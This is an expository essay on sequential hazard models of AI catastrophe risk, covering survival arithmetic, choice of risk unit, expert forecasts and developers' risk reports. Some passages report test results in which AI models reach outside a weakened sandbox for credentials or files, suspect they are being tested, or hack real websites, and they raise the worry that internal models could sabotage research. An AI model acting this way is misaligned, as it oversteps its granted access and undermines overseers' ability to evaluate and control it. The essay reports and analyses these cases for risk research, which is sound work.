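# Sequential hazard models of AI risk across model generations and deployments

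## One event or many: the question and the basic quantities

A sequential hazard model of AI risk is used to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe that could happen on any of many separate occasions. An occasion might be the arrival of a new generation of AI models, the deployment of a model, or just a month. Catastrophe here means something irreversible, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI. Economists already model environmental catastrophes in a similar way, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) applies the method to AI companies and to rules that might slow them down. A simpler approach treats the danger as one event with one probability, which makes the chance that one person's money or work changes anything look tiny. The main question is whether work that makes every occasion slightly safer has a better chance of making a difference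 than that.

### A gift of $10,000

The numbers behind the worry come from *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), in which the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. They put the probability of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction at no less than 0.1% over the coming century. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Neither number is a measurement, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Their estimates are deliberately low, and the two surveys they cite both have a median estimate of 5% for the risk.

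Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, works out what this means for a single donor with $10,000. Removing 1% of a 0.1% risk lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. That is what the whole $1 billion buys. The donor supplies one hundred-thousandth of the money, and if she gets a proportional share of the effect, then

0.001 × 0.01 × (10,000 / 1,000,000,000) = 1 in 10 billion.

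(Greaves and MacAskill arrive at the same figure for a $10,000 gift, but their sentence has $10 billion where the arithmetic needs $1 billion.)

Raising the assumed risk from 0.1% to 5% makes the donor's chance fifty times larger, but at 1 in 200 million it is still far smaller than the chances people normally think about. The size of the budget matters more. Greaves and MacAskill see nothing fanatical in a society spending $1 billion for a 1 in 100,000 chance, but are less sure about an individual acting on a 1 in 10 billion chance.

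The case for such a gift rests on the size of the stakes. Kosonen compares it with giving $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. That donation would save about 2.5 lives. One ten-billionth of 25 billion is also 2.5, so the AI safety gift does more good on average if the expected number of people in the far future exceeds 25 billion. A steady population of 11 billion with 80-year lives would reach that number in about 182 years.

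Some philosophers would still ignore so small a chance. They favor probability discounting, the view that decisions should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, because a person who multiplies every probability by its payoff would have to give money to any stranger who promises a large enough magical reward.

### Models in generations

Kosonen's calculation uses a single probability for a whole century, but AI development does not look much like a single event. Developers keep replacing their strongest model with a more capable one, and they have to judge the danger again each time.

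One developer's published risk ratings illustrate this. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from its Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". By the time it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had raised its rating to "low" for catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic rated the risk "low" again for its next release, in November.

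Over the same period, one kind of bad behavior became much rarer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could not be solved inside it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is some evidence that risk does not have to rise with every generation. The evidence is weaker because the newest models also voiced more suspicion than other recent Claude models that they were in a test, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behavior harder to predict.

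In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, treats AI safety as a problem with successive stages. Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range as both move. In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next stage's AIs will not destroy humanity, and that humanity fails if they don't have it. He draws a line between safe and unsafe systems, though he grants that safety is really a matter of degree. A hazard model replaces that line with a probability of failure at each stage.

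This picture is attractive to a donor because safety work may carry over from one model generation to the next. In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that continues to protect later, stronger models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) has the same mechanism, with a fixed addition to the stock halving every later hazard. If the world works like that, a gift that pays for research today reduces the risk a little at the next generation and again at the one after.

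It may not work like that. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. Anthropic's April report also describes errors the company found in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The company did not think these errors posed significant safety risks for a model of that capability, but it wrote that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

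A further question is whether people's choices affect the odds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that when he entered the field, people sometimes imagined building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects this view. He thinks the risk depends on how developers train and test their models, whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, and how societies govern them. He says this while explaining why he works on AI at all, and he runs a company that builds it, so his view is weak evidence of how far good choices can reduce the risk. But the logical point is sound, and a hazard model can accommodate it by letting the probability of disaster in each generation depend on what people do beforehand.

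Amodei adds that the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. Small risks add up when they are repeated. A risk of 0.1% at each of twenty model generations comes to about 2% in total.

### Hazard, survival and total risk

The *hazard*, written h, is the probability that catastrophe happens at a given event, provided that it has not happened before. This condition is needed because the catastrophes are terminal, meaning that they end the series: if the eleventh generation of models caused a permanent loss of control, nobody would face the twelfth.

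The *survival probability*, S, is the probability of getting through all the events. To find it, take the chance of getting through each one, which is 1 − h, and multiply:

S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

The *total risk*, R, is the probability that catastrophe happens somewhere in the series, so R = 1 − S.

Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard is 2% at each of 20 generations. Then S = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.668, and R is about 33%.

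| Generations | Hazards added up | Survival probability (S) | Total risk (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.980 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.904 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.817 | 18.3% |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.668 | 33.2% |

Adding twenty hazards of 2% gives 40%, which overstates the total risk. The chance of reaching the twentieth generation is only 68%, so that generation adds about 1.4 percentage points to the total, not 2.

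The hazards need not be equal. If they rise evenly from 1% at the first generation to 3% at the twentieth, the total risk is still 33%.

The sum in the second column is useful in its own right. It is the *cumulative hazard*, H, and it leads to survival by a short formula:

S = e^(−H), where e is about 2.718.

The formula works because 1 − h is close to e^(−h) when h is small, and multiplying powers of e adds their exponents. In the example, H is 0.40 and e^(−0.40) is 0.670, while the exact survival probability is 0.668. The approximation is poor for large separate hazards. A single event with a hazard of 50% leaves a survival probability of 0.50, but the formula gives 0.61. The formula is exact when risk accumulates continuously and the hazard is a rate, such as a risk per month. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is then 0.12, and the probability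 of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

The formula can also convert a probability into a cumulative hazard. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe between the full automation of software engineering and the arrival of AI that outclasses top human experts at almost everything. Gan converts that probability into a cumulative hazard of about 1.386.

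The invented example has both more events and a far higher total risk than Kosonen's, and these two changes have to be considered separately to see what a sequential model adds. The use of a series doesn't explain the whole gap between the 33% in the table and her 0.1%. Her figure could itself be the total over twenty generations, each with a hazard of about 0.005%.

### Lowering a risk and making the difference

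A donor can lower the risk of an AI catastrophe without changing whether one happens. Kosonen divides the possibilities into three. In the first, with a probability of about 0.1%, AI causes a catastrophe whether or not the donor gives. In the second, with a probability of 1 in 10 billion, a catastrophe happens only if she doesn't give. In the third, with a probability of about 99.9%, there is no catastrophe either way.

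If the estimates are right, the donor certainly lowers the risk but almost certainly does not change the outcome. A contribution's *difference-making probability* is the probability that it makes the outcome better. In Kosonen's case, this equals the reduction in risk, 1 in 10 billion.

They are equal only because her three possibilities leave out a fourth, in which the gift causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. Safety work could do that, for instance, by making a dangerous model look ready for release. If a gift has a 3 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2 in 10 billion chance of causing one, it lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion, but its difference-making probability is 3 in 10 billion.

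In a series of model generations, a contribution that prevents a catastrophe at the third generation does not guarantee safety at the fourth, so how much it improves the final outcome depends on the later hazards.

Some philosophers doubt that difference-making is the right thing to look for. Julia Nefsky, whose view Kosonen discusses, holds that an act can help to cause an outcome even when the outcome does not depend on it. In her example, a vote can help to elect the better candidate even though he would have won without it, provided that when the voter casts it the result is still open and depends on whether enough people vote that way. A gift to AI safety might help in the same sense. That would give the donor a reason to act, but it would not change the 1 in 10 billion figure.

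To find out whether a series of events changes that number, one has to decide what counts as one event, estimate the hazard at each, and calculate how much a single contribution changes the probability of survival. The result depends on whether the events share a common cause, whether the contribution still works on later models, and when the danger ends, if it does. Only then can one consider whether the view that some chances are too small to count applies to the resulting probability.

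## Choosing what counts as one risk event

Twenty model generations with a hazard of 2% each carry a total risk of about 33%. That figure depends on the assumptions that a generation is the right unit to count and that the catastrophe can happen only once. People who agree completely about the dangers of AI can reach different totals if they make these choices differently or convert between them incorrectly.

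### Which catastrophes end the series

A terminal catastrophe ends the series, whereas the series continues after a recoverable harm, which can happen again. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats even a civilization-scale disaster as recoverable if humans survive, enough of civilization's capacity remains or can return, and people keep or can regain meaningful control over their future. A collapse that permanently destroys that capacity is terminal even if many people survive it, so the number of deaths does not determine whether a catastrophe is terminal. The survival formula covers only terminal catastrophes, and recoverable harms require a different calculation.

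It can be hard to say when a terminal catastrophe happens. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for slowing down American AI companies, points out that an AI takeover would probably take many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. A late marker of takeover would be the death of more than a billion people. Early markers would be a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's own data center, or the US government losing the ability to shut down the leading AI companies. The Project prefers early markers because governments may lose the power to intervene well before a late one, although it finds early markers somewhat vague and possibly harder to agree on. A late marker also distorts a hazard model, because several generations of AI might arrive between the actual loss of control and the recorded catastrophe, and the model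 would count each of them as survived.

Most writing on existential risk from AI has assumed a sudden catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking over the world, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

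Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has polluted public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance and insecure household devices are widespread. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organize a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A less damaged society might have recovered from the same attack.

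On the accumulative hypothesis, the hazard at each event depends on the damage already done. Suppose the terminal hazard starts at 0.5% per event and doubles after each recoverable disaster. Over ten events with no disasters, the total risk is 4.9%. If disasters follow the third, sixth and ninth events, the hazard rises to 1%, 2% and then 4%, and the total risk is 13.6% (own calculation). The doubling is invented, and the example assumes no recovery from the damage. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, which would lower the hazard again.

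Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, and she cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how damage could become global, but not why it would be permanent, and the world did recover from the pandemic's disruption. She also grants that the monitoring systems needed to track the build-up require a lot of development, and she doesn't specify the critical thresholds. The hypothesis therefore gives a modeler a good reason to let hazards depend on past damage, but little help in deciding by how much.

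Some harms may not involve separate events. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes harms that develop through repeated everyday use, without any one interaction clearly breaking a safety requirement. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental improvements in AI can weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labor and thinking. For such harms, it makes more sense to count time than events. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses an extinction hazard that, in one version, rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady economic growth adds the same amount to the hazard every year. This captures the slow build-up, but the hazard depends on the size of the economy rather than the damage, so it would rise just as fast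 in a society that repaired its institutions while continuing to grow.

### Generations, deployments, months and centuries

Counting by *model generation* fits how developers work, since they test each new model and can apply what they learn to the next one. But generations need not be equally dangerous. In the scenario that Gan builds from the AI Futures Project's numbers, 18 months of full-speed development carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in roughly the last three months. If a new generation arrived every three months, the first five would have a combined risk of about 29%, while the sixth would have a hazard of about 65% (own calculation). Assuming six equal hazards of 21% would give the same 75% total but a badly wrong picture of when protection matters most.

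One model can also be released in several ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists staged release to limited groups, access through online services, and licenses that prohibit harmful uses, and notes that such choices can substantially affect exposure to risk. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a method for estimating AI risk continually, likewise holds that risk does not depend on the model alone. It defines risk as expected harm over a stated period, which can change when the data, computing resources or deployment conditions change. Expected harm differs from a hazard, but a hazard can also depend on these conditions. If each *deployment* is an event, a chatbot and an agent with access to a company's servers can have different hazards even though the same model runs both. This definition leaves out anything that happens before a deployment or without one.

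A *company-month* is one company's operation for one month. This unit is convenient for regulation because assessors can estimate the risk of a company's next month whether or not it launches anything, and they can include training, internal use and security. It is less useful for identifying what causes the danger, since a month in which a company trains a much stronger model may be very different from the month before.

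Treating a *century* as one risk event suits the broad budget question that Greaves and MacAskill ask about AI safety. It is little help to a donor funding research that will be out of date in five years, because she can't tell how much of the century's risk falls within those years.

### State and step hazard

Counting risk by month also tends to capture different dangers than counting it by generation. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the risks of being in a certain state from the risks of moving to a new one. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on a discussion site for effective altruists, gives asteroids as an example of a *state* risk. An impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 just because there is another year in which it could happen. A *step* risk comes with the transition itself, and its size doesn't generally depend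 on how long the transition takes.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligence as a single risk event. Afterwards, either a catastrophe would have happened or the superintelligence could prevent all further ones. Gan instead spreads the risk over the whole rise in capability and includes both state and step hazards. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, since the longer it runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

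For separate generations, the cumulative hazard is

H = (state hazard per month × months at that level, added up over all levels) + (step hazard, added up over all advances).

Suppose there are ten generations, leaving safety research aside for now. Each advance adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, and each model stays at the frontier for four months with a state hazard of 0.005 a month (own calculation).

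| Path | State part | Step part | H | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months per generation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Eight months per generation | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 39% |
| Four months per generation, plus one 12-month pause | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 30% |

Slowing down adds months of state hazard but leaves total step hazard unchanged. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because existing models remain in use. The ten advances still happen after the pause, so the step part of the table stays the same.

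This is a strong argument against slowing down only if nobody learns anything in the extra months. In Gan's model, safety research continues during a pause and lowers both kinds of hazard. A 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month period adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the first models are not very dangerous, and the knowledge gained in that year reduces the rest of the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. Pausing at the end would be far riskier, because the state hazard is by then about 0.6 a month and a one-month pause would carry a risk of over 40% (own calculation). These figures depend on Gan's assumption that state and step hazard are equal at full speed, which was chosen for the scenario, not measured.

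The claim that speed doesn't affect step hazard is also an assumption. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) let the monthly hazard vary with the speed of technological progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the monthly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of months, so it multiplies the step hazard by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, the step hazard stays the same, as in Gan's model. Doubling the speed raises the step hazard by 41% if ζ is 1.5 and lowers it by 29% if ζ is 0.5. A developer in a hurry may test each new model less thoroughly, and two risky projects may be harder to watch at once than in sequence. Either would push ζ above 1, and slowing down would then reduce step hazard even without new safety research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave the value of ζ open.

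### Converting between units

A modeler who wants to change the unit without changing the danger has to keep the survival probability the same. If the hazard over a long period is h, and the period consists of n equal parts with the same hazard, the hazard for each part is

1 − (1 − h)^(1/n).

A hazard of 10% a year is equivalent to 0.87% a month or 0.029% a day, compounded over the year.

Dividing a risk by the number of months works well enough for small risks but not for large ones. Dividing a 75% risk over 18 months by 18 gives 4.2% a month, which compounds to only about 54% over the full period. The correct monthly figure is 7.4%. Cumulative hazards are easier to use because they can be divided and added directly. A 75% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, or 0.077 for each of the 18 months.

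A monthly hazard rate isn't quite a monthly probability, and it can be greater than 1. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the rate reaches 1.20 a month at the end. If it stayed there for a month, the probability of catastrophe that month would be 1 − e^(−1.20), or about 70%.

Dividing a year into days makes each hazard look tiny but doesn't change the risk for the year. The 10% annual risk above is only about 1 in 3,500 per day, which someone might be tempted to ignore.

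Dividing the century into daily risk events doesn't change the estimated benefit of the donation in the $10,000 example either. If the century's 0.1% risk is spread over its days, and the donor's gift lowers each day's hazard by the same tiny fraction it was assumed to lower the century's risk, total risk still falls by 1 in 10 billion. A sequential model can give a larger estimate only if it changes an assumption about the world, such as the total amount of danger or how long her contribution keeps working.

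Comparisons between industries go wrong in the same way. The AI Futures Project contrasts its example limit for AI companies, a 1 in 100 chance of existential catastrophe per month, with the US aviation regulator's limit of 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure condition. The two figures differ by a factor of 10 million, but they cover different lengths of time. Spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month, the AI limit is about 1 in 73,000 an hour, which is still some 14,000 times the aviation limit (own calculation), and the catastrophe it refers to is far worse.

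### A cap of 1% a month

The limit comes from the form of regulation the Project prefers in the long run. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government could then require every company to stay below a limit such as 1% existential risk per month.

A company that incurred the full 1% every month for 18 months would have a total risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or 16.5%. Five companies doing the same, with independent risks, would accumulate 90 company-months and a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. If all five companies' models shared a flaw, their catastrophes could overlap, which would make the total lower.

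| Companies, each at 1% a month | Total risk over 18 months | Total risk over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 26.0% |
| 3 | 41.9% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 59.5% | 77.9% |

(Own calculation.)

The AI Futures Project considers an example with three companies, in which regulation reduces the risk from 75% to around 40%. It translates the 40% into an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month, which agrees with the table's 41.9% for 18 months. But the Project's 18-month figure is for development at full speed, and the regulation is supposed to slow development. If regulation used the whole year of delay that the Project thinks the United States could take before China caught up, the period would last 30 months. The total risk from three companies at 1% per month each would then be about 60%, and keeping it at 40% would require an average of about 0.57% per company per month (own calculation).

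The maximum monthly risk can also be higher than the average. The AI Futures Project expects the early months to be less dangerous than the later ones, so it would set the monthly maximum above 1%. Gan's version of the cap is about 1.6% per company. At full speed, the three companies together stay under the cap for the first 13 months and then exceed it, so multiplying the cap by the number of months would overstate the risk of the early period.

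### Double counting, missing actors and internal use

A modeler can double count risk by misreading whose hazard a number describes. Suppose an expert puts the risk from the whole industry at 3% a month, and a modeler gives that 3% to each of three companies. The total risk over 18 months goes from 42% to 81% (own calculation). The baseline model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, avoids this by dividing the industry's hazard among the companies, so adding a company doesn't raise the total if research effort stays the same. A separate version gives every company a fixed hazard of its own. In the calibrated cases of that version, adding companies raises total risk even when each company puts a smaller share of its computing power into making its models more capable. Either treatment can be reasonable, but a modeler has to know whether the original estimate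 was for the whole industry or for each company. A modeler also double counts by adding a hazard for each launch to a monthly hazard that already includes launches.

Leaving out an actor understates the total risk. The AI Futures Project's proposals cover companies in the United States, but a catastrophe that starts elsewhere would end the series for everyone. If three companies each keep their risk to 1% a month and a fourth developer outside the rules has a monthly risk of 3%, the total risk over 18 months rises from 42% to 66% (own calculation). The list of actors should also include thieves. Westover (2026) warns in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that someone could steal a company's research methods and use them harmfully even if the company never builds a dangerous model.

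A count of deployments would miss that theft and any model that never leaves the company. The AI Futures Project worries that capable models used for AI research could sabotage it and align the next model to themselves. This could happen before any customer saw either model. A count of company-months can include this internal use if the assessors have enough access to see it. Counting only deployments may even make the problem worse. Westover argues that rules that block dangerous deployments give companies a reason to release fewer models and run fewer tests in which a model might behave badly. The number of recorded events could then fall while the companies' internal models became more dangerous.

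## Estimating the hazard of each event

No terminal AI catastrophe has happened yet, so researchers can't estimate its hazard by counting past events, as insurers do with house fires. They have to use forecasts, scenarios, the record of survival so far, or developers' assessments of their own models. The resulting estimates differ by a factor of thousands, partly because they measure different things.

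### Turning forecasts into hazards

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025. The experts rated 24 AI risks for the following five years, in three rounds. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts read each other's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds and can change their own answers. Assuming companies and governments add no new protections, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyber-offense and weapons development.

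The experts' 21.5% probability over five years corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − 0.215) = 0.242. This gives a probability of about 4.7% per year, or 1.6% per model generation if a new generation arrives every four months (own calculation). The annual and per-generation figures assume a constant hazard over the five years, but the experts gave only one probability for the whole period.

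A bigger problem is that the survey's catastrophes need not be terminal. An outcome counts if it kills more than a million people, causes more than $100 billion in damage, or does civilization-scale harm to something intangible such as democratic norms. A society can recover from losing $100 billion. An outcome can also count toward the 21.5% without killing anyone, although Axios, in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, described a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions". Saeri and colleagues also cite an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That is about 0.04% a year, less than a hundredth of the 4.7% above (own calculation).

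A modeler also can't simply add up the risks, because the categories overlap. Axios lists the other four of the top five as weapons and cyberattacks (21%), power centralization (18%), competition between developers (16.6%) and false information (12.8%). An AI that helped someone make a bioweapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition is dangerous largely because it leads developers to release unsafe systems. If all five risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%. If every catastrophe in the other four categories also counted as a case of dangerous capabilities, it would be 21.5% (own calculation). Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across the 10% line.

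The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is more useful for a hazard model because it has forecasts for several dates. In May and June 2026, the Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert puts the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

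Subtracting the cumulative hazard at one date from the cumulative hazard at a later date gives the hazard between them. With rapid progress, the cumulative hazard is 0.010 by 2030 and 0.051 by 2050, so the hazard over those 20 years is 0.041, or about 0.21% a year.

| Period | Hazard per year, slow progress | Hazard per year, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.018% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.046% | 0.21% |
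| 2051 to 2100 | 0.020% | 0.11% |

(Own calculation, taking each date as the end of the year.)

If progress is rapid, the hazard stays level until 2050 and then halves. I don't read much into that pattern, since the forecasts are round numbers.

If the median for 2030 had been 0.5% instead of 1%, the hazard would have doubled after 2030 instead of staying level (own calculation). The medians at different dates may also come from different experts.

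A death toll of 10% doesn't make a catastrophe terminal either. The panelists also disagreed about how disasters affect each other. Some expected smaller ones to prompt protective rules before anything on this scale happened. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis instead holds that each disaster makes the next more dangerous. There may well be smaller disasters to learn from, since the median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, which is about 3.9% a year (own calculation).

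### What the 75% scenario assumes

The largest hazards in the recent literature come from a scenario. Gan starts with the AI Futures Project's 75% chance of catastrophe during the takeoff, an 18-month period of full-speed development. That chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, and Gan has to decide how to spread it over the 18 months.

Gan measures capability on a scale, F, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. The danger per unit of capability grows exponentially, and three quarters of it falls in the upper half of the scale. For this to happen, the danger per unit has to triple over each half, so it is nine times as high at the end as at the start. The cumulative hazard up to capability F is then

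H(F) = ln 4 × (9^F − 1) / 8.

At the halfway point, 9^F is 3, which gives a quarter of the total. If ten model generations divide the scale into equal steps, the first has a hazard of 4.2% and the tenth 26.5% (own calculation).

These numbers all rest on judgments or assumptions, not measurements. The 75% and the 18 months are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the equal split between state and step hazard and the late concentration of danger are Gan's assumptions. The rate at which safety research lowers the hazard comes from the Project's judgment that regulation would cut the risk to about 40%. Gan says plainly that the numbers are not estimates. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) treats 75% as the upper end of a range and also reports results for 25%. That paper and Gan's paper on racing companies use the same calibration, so their agreement about the hazard is not independent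 evidence for it.

Other forecasts are lower. Gan cites the group Samotsvety Forecasting's estimate of a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. If the total risk is 5% and the shape stays the same, the tenth generation's hazard is 1.1% instead of 26.5% (own calculation).

Some of Gan's results still hold after such a change. For example, the minimum productivity of safety research needed to meet both a risk cap and a deadline stays the same if the regulator lowers the cap in proportion. The model of racing companies is more sensitive. When the total risk is below about 11.8%, Gan finds no strength of competition that would make companies race as fast as the scenario assumes. The scenario helps work out what follows if the AI Futures Project is right about the danger, but it can't show whether the Project is right.

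### What survival so far can show

Humanity has survived every model generation so far, which is some evidence that the hazard has not been enormous. Suppose that there have been ten generations with the same hazard, h. The chance of surviving them all is (1 − h)¹⁰, and the 95% upper bound is the hazard at which this chance falls to 5%:

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26% (own calculation).

The record does not rule out a hazard of 20% per generation, which would mean a total risk of 89% over the next ten generations.

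The upper bound falls slowly as the record gets longer. It is roughly 3 divided by the number of generations, so getting it below 2% takes 149 generations and getting it below 0.1% takes almost 3,000. Measuring the record in months instead of generations doesn't add evidence. If the ten generations took 36 months, the upper bound is 8.0% per month, which compounds to the same 26% per generation.

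Ten survived generations should only slightly change the estimate of someone who already has an opinion about the hazard. If her best guess is 1%, and she gives it as much weight as a hundred earlier observations, she should lower it to about 0.91% (own calculation).

The bound also assumes a constant hazard, but the main reason for worry is that later models will be more capable. In Gan's scenario, the whole takeoff has a 75% chance of catastrophe, yet the chance of getting through the first half of the capability scale is 71%. If the total risk were 5%, that chance would be 99%. Surviving the first half is therefore only 1.4 times as likely in the much safer scenario (own calculation), so it is weak evidence about which scenario is correct.

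There are far more data on smaller incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, mentions an evaluation in which an AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. It hacked real websites in three incidents, or about one for every 47,000 times it had access (own calculation). To get from this rate to a terminal hazard, a modeler would need to know what fraction of such incidents would end in catastrophe, which nobody knows. The count also includes only incidents that someone has found, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discovered the problem only in a large retrospective review that it began after events at OpenAI.

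### Developers' ratings of their own models

Developers know things about their models that outside forecasters don't, so their risk reports might be the best source for estimating the hazard of a single generation. Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 report. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company was making heavy internal use of an unreleased model, Model 2, for coding and data generation. A risk report can cover such a model even though no customer uses it.

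Anthropic divides the risk by type of misalignment and breaks the risk from each type into the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This structure looks promising for a hazard model, but the report gives no usable probability because Anthropic rates the factors in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". The total risk over twenty generations is 18% if "low" means 1% per generation, but 0.2% if it means 0.01% (own calculation).

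If the factors were given numbers, their product would be an expected harm, which is not enough to estimate the hazard. A 1% chance of some harm has the same expected harm as a 0.01% chance of a harm a hundred times worse, but perhaps only the worse harm would be terminal.

A developer's rating can also rise because its measurements have become less informative, even if the hazard hasn't changed. As Mowshowitz explains, Anthropic's arguments pointed to a "very low" risk from the kinds of misalignment it considered, but it chose "low" out of caution. Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability.

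Mowshowitz accepts the overall rating but finds several of the arguments weak. Many of them rely on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving undetected, and Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the other claims fail too. Multiplying the factors as if they were independent could therefore badly understate the risk. Mowshowitz also notes that the report covers misalignment risk only from existing models, so it offers little help to a donor who wants to know the risk over the next five years.

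In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research and development as very low. The research organization METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this rating. A poorly supported rating can still be correct, but it is a weak basis for a numerical hazard estimate.

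The table converts the available numbers to a hazard per generation, assuming a new generation every four months.

| Source | Outcome | Hazard per generation |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress, to 2030 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 0.006% |
| Tournament cited by Saeri and colleagues | Human extinction | 0.013% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress, to 2030 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 0.07% |
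| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | A million deaths, $100 billion in damage or similar | 1.6% |
| Ten generations survived, 95% upper bound | Any terminal catastrophe | 26% |
| Gan's scenario, average over 18 months | Permanent loss of human control | 26.5% |

(Own calculation.)

The highest figure is more than 4,000 times the lowest. Some of the gap arises because the estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Gan's figure, for example, covers only 18 months of extremely fast progress. The illustrative 2% hazard used at the beginning is within the range, but it is about 27 times the hazard implied by the LEAP experts' forecast, even with rapid progress.

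### Why the shape of the hazard is hard to learn

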